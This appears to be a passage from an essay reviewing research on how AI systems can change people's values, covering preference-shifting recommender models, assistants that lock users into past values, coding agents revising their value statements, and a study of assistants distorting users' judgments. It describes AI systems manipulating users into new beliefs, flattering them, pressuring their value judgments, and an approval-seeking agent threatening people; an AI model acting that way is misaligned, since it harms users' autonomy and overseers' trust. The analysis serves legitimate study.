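- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world s and mind θ to world s′ and mind θ′
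- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give to that action and its result when in state of mind θ

An ordinary decision problem of this kind has a single reward function, R. In this model, the reward function can differ between states of mind, so the same action can get different scores, and the model does not specify which score should count. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so not every change of reward function is a value change.

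In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, and scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him one. A single exposure converts him, and he then scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The table applies them to Bob over ten steps.

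| Objective | Whose scores count | Never showing him theories | Always showing them | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Never shows them |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | 100 | 1,000 | Always shows them |
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step, added up | 100 | 800 | Always shows them |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | 10 | −100 | Never shows them |
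| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each step without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Never shows them |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his mind develops | 100 | Forbidden | Never shows them |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer prefers | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on the designer |
| Unanimous approval | Those of every Bob who could come about, each with a veto | 100 and −1,000 | −1,000 and 1,000 | Never shows them |

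Using Bob's initial scores seems to work well only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him back if he began to have doubts.

The initial scores cause a different problem for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that uses his initial scores will encourage him to become one and keep him at it, even though he is miserable. Adding up his scores from every step would avoid this, but a system with that objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

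Shortening the period over which the system plans doesn't reliably help. Under the real-time objective, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. But clickbait scores well immediately and reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that plans over a short period will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

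Unanimous approval is the most cautious objective that still permits influence. The system may follow a plan only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing. Among the permitted plans, it picks one for which there is no alternative that some versions like more and none like less. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in both cases the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

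Another of their examples suggests why a better formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she wants the nudges, including at times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these scores has to treat the two cases alike. It must either rule out nudging Diana or allow the influence that makes Bob a conspiracy theorist.

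A designer could add more information, such as the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false. That would probably settle his case, but not a case like Aneri's choice of career, where neither self is mistaken about the world. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anybody could include everything relevant to every case.

Another limitation for reflective endorsement is that the model's reward functions score what the system does, not changes from one reward function to another. Diana can approve of a nudge, but she cannot directly express a wish to become someone who enjoys exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include such preferences. Even then, tired Diana and energetic Diana might disagree about the change, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

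Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use something much like the real-time objective. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers is closer to the final objective, because people rate each answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why such models flatter their users.

### Stopping the learning too early or too late

A designer might let an agent learn from rewards and stop the learning once the agent's desires look good, instead of writing down the right values. But it is hard to know when to stop, because if learning goes on too long, the agent's desires may come to match the rewards, including any mistakes in them. An agent that gets a reward whenever people express approval could come to want the approval itself and threaten people to get it.

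If learning stops too early, the agent keeps whatever it happened to want at that point. Those desires may depend on the order of its experiences, much as the woman's decision about her half-brother depended on which relative she considered first. The agent may also have only a vague idea of something like human flourishing, and will later have to apply it to situations nobody foresaw. A person could revise such an idea by consulting her own reactions, but an agent whose desires no longer change may have nothing comparable to consult.

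A more promising approach is to block only some learning. People do this when they refuse to try cigarettes because they don't want to develop a craving, but stay open to new music. This is a limit on causes and has the same weakness, because the designer has to know in advance which experiences would corrupt the agent and which would educate it.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

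Even an assistant that has learned someone's values accurately can be a problem if those values later change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that best suit current social conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people and random exploration, each step changes V and M by

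change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her with strength α, while experience pulls her towards current norms with strength w. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ, but the picture is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant in effect pulls her towards her earlier self.

If norms move steadily by v at each step, these two equations imply that her values will eventually trail behind them by

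(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Suppose v is 1 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, she trails by 10. With an assistant whose α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, she trails by 30. If the assistant updates faster, with a λ of 0.5, the gap falls to 14. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main conclusion of Tomašev and colleagues, that an assistant that doesn't adapt can lock people into outdated values.

They also describe "trust traps". In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values. A user and an assistant can therefore agree perfectly while both lose touch with the world around them, and the user has no reason to stop trusting the assistant.

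The model measures how well people keep up with changing norms, not whether they should. If a society grew crueller, a woman who stayed kind would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. But a designer who used the model to decide how quickly an assistant should adapt would need some other way to tell stubbornness from integrity.

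### Coding agents that revise their stated values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested what happens when agents work under different written values. They used Claude Code, a programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 5. At the start of every session the agent read a short statement of one of four types of value:

- openness to change
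- conservation, meaning an emphasis on tradition and security
- self-enhancement
- self-transcendence, meaning concern for others and the wider world

One control group had no values, and another read an irrelevant text of similar length.

The agents worked on six programming tasks, such as packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048. Each group did ten runs of each task, with 15 sessions of up to half an hour per run. In the main experiment, the values stayed fixed, and the researchers scored the finished programs on problems the agents had not seen.

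| Statement | Difference from having no values | p |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | under 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

The difference is the chance that a run with the statement beats a run without values, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, +0.38 means runs with the openness statement won about 69 percent of these comparisons. The statements also affected what the agents built, including the size and complexity of their programs.

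When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values, the differences in performance narrowed, as the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing did better. Perhaps the agents edited their value statements back towards what the model would have done anyway. If they had been learning which values worked, the best performers shouldn't have declined, although some of that decline could be because their earlier results were partly luck. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values.

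The experiment provides little evidence about whether the revisions were acceptable. Two agents can get similar scores while following quite different values, and a high score at packing circles doesn't make a value worth having. It is also unclear whether the agent cares about bold changes for their own sake or treats the instruction to prefer them only as advice on how to do the task.

### Looking for regret in real conversations

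In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and rated whether each could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

They illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant distorts her beliefs if it convinces her that the forest is only scrubland. It distorts her value judgment if she knows what is there but the assistant pressures her into putting economic needs first. It distorts her action if it drafts a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

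An assistant can also help a user clarify what she cares about and leave the judgment to her. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the assistant instead called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about those relationships without asking what mattered to them.

The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe risks to value judgments were also below that rate. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These assistants have so many users that even a low rate can affect many people.

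The ratings mostly measure potential harm, because the researchers could see only single conversations, not the users' values or later lives. They did find some users who sent messages the assistant had written and regretted it afterwards, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These regrets are better evidence of harm than a rating alone, but they can't show how common the harm is. Some people may have regretted a message without telling the assistant, and people whose values had changed along with their judgment may have had no regrets.

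Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues think this may reflect a conflict between what people like at the time and what is good for them later, though some people may want to defer to the assistant. In either case, training a model only to earn immediate approval could make the problem worse.

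Most of these cases aren't strictly value changes. A woman who lets an assistant decide whether her boyfriend is selfish may still care about the same things and have only let the assistant apply her values for her. But if she does this for years, she may lose track of what she would have thought herself.

### Approval that training produces

The model's own approval calls for even more caution. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often train models partly on text generated from a specification or constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. Suppose a developer asks such a model whether it endorses the document on reflection. If training on a very different document would have produced a yes that sounded just as sincere, the answer is only self-ratification, and any reasons the model gives may also come from the training.

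A model that consistently approves of its values may be less likely to try to change them. Its approval could therefore be evidence that the values have what Yudkowsky calls reflective stability, though not that the values are good.

A model's objections to the document it was trained on would be more informative than its approval. Suppose the developer trains separate copies of a model on three different documents and asks each copy to assess all three. If every copy prefers its own document, their approval probably comes from training. If the copies trained on one document keep objecting to the same rule in it, the developer has a better reason to examine that rule, since training pushed them towards accepting it. People can then check the objection, for example by working through a case in which the rule conflicts with another. The copies would still share whatever they learned before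 this training, so even a criticism they all made could come from the same earlier mistake.
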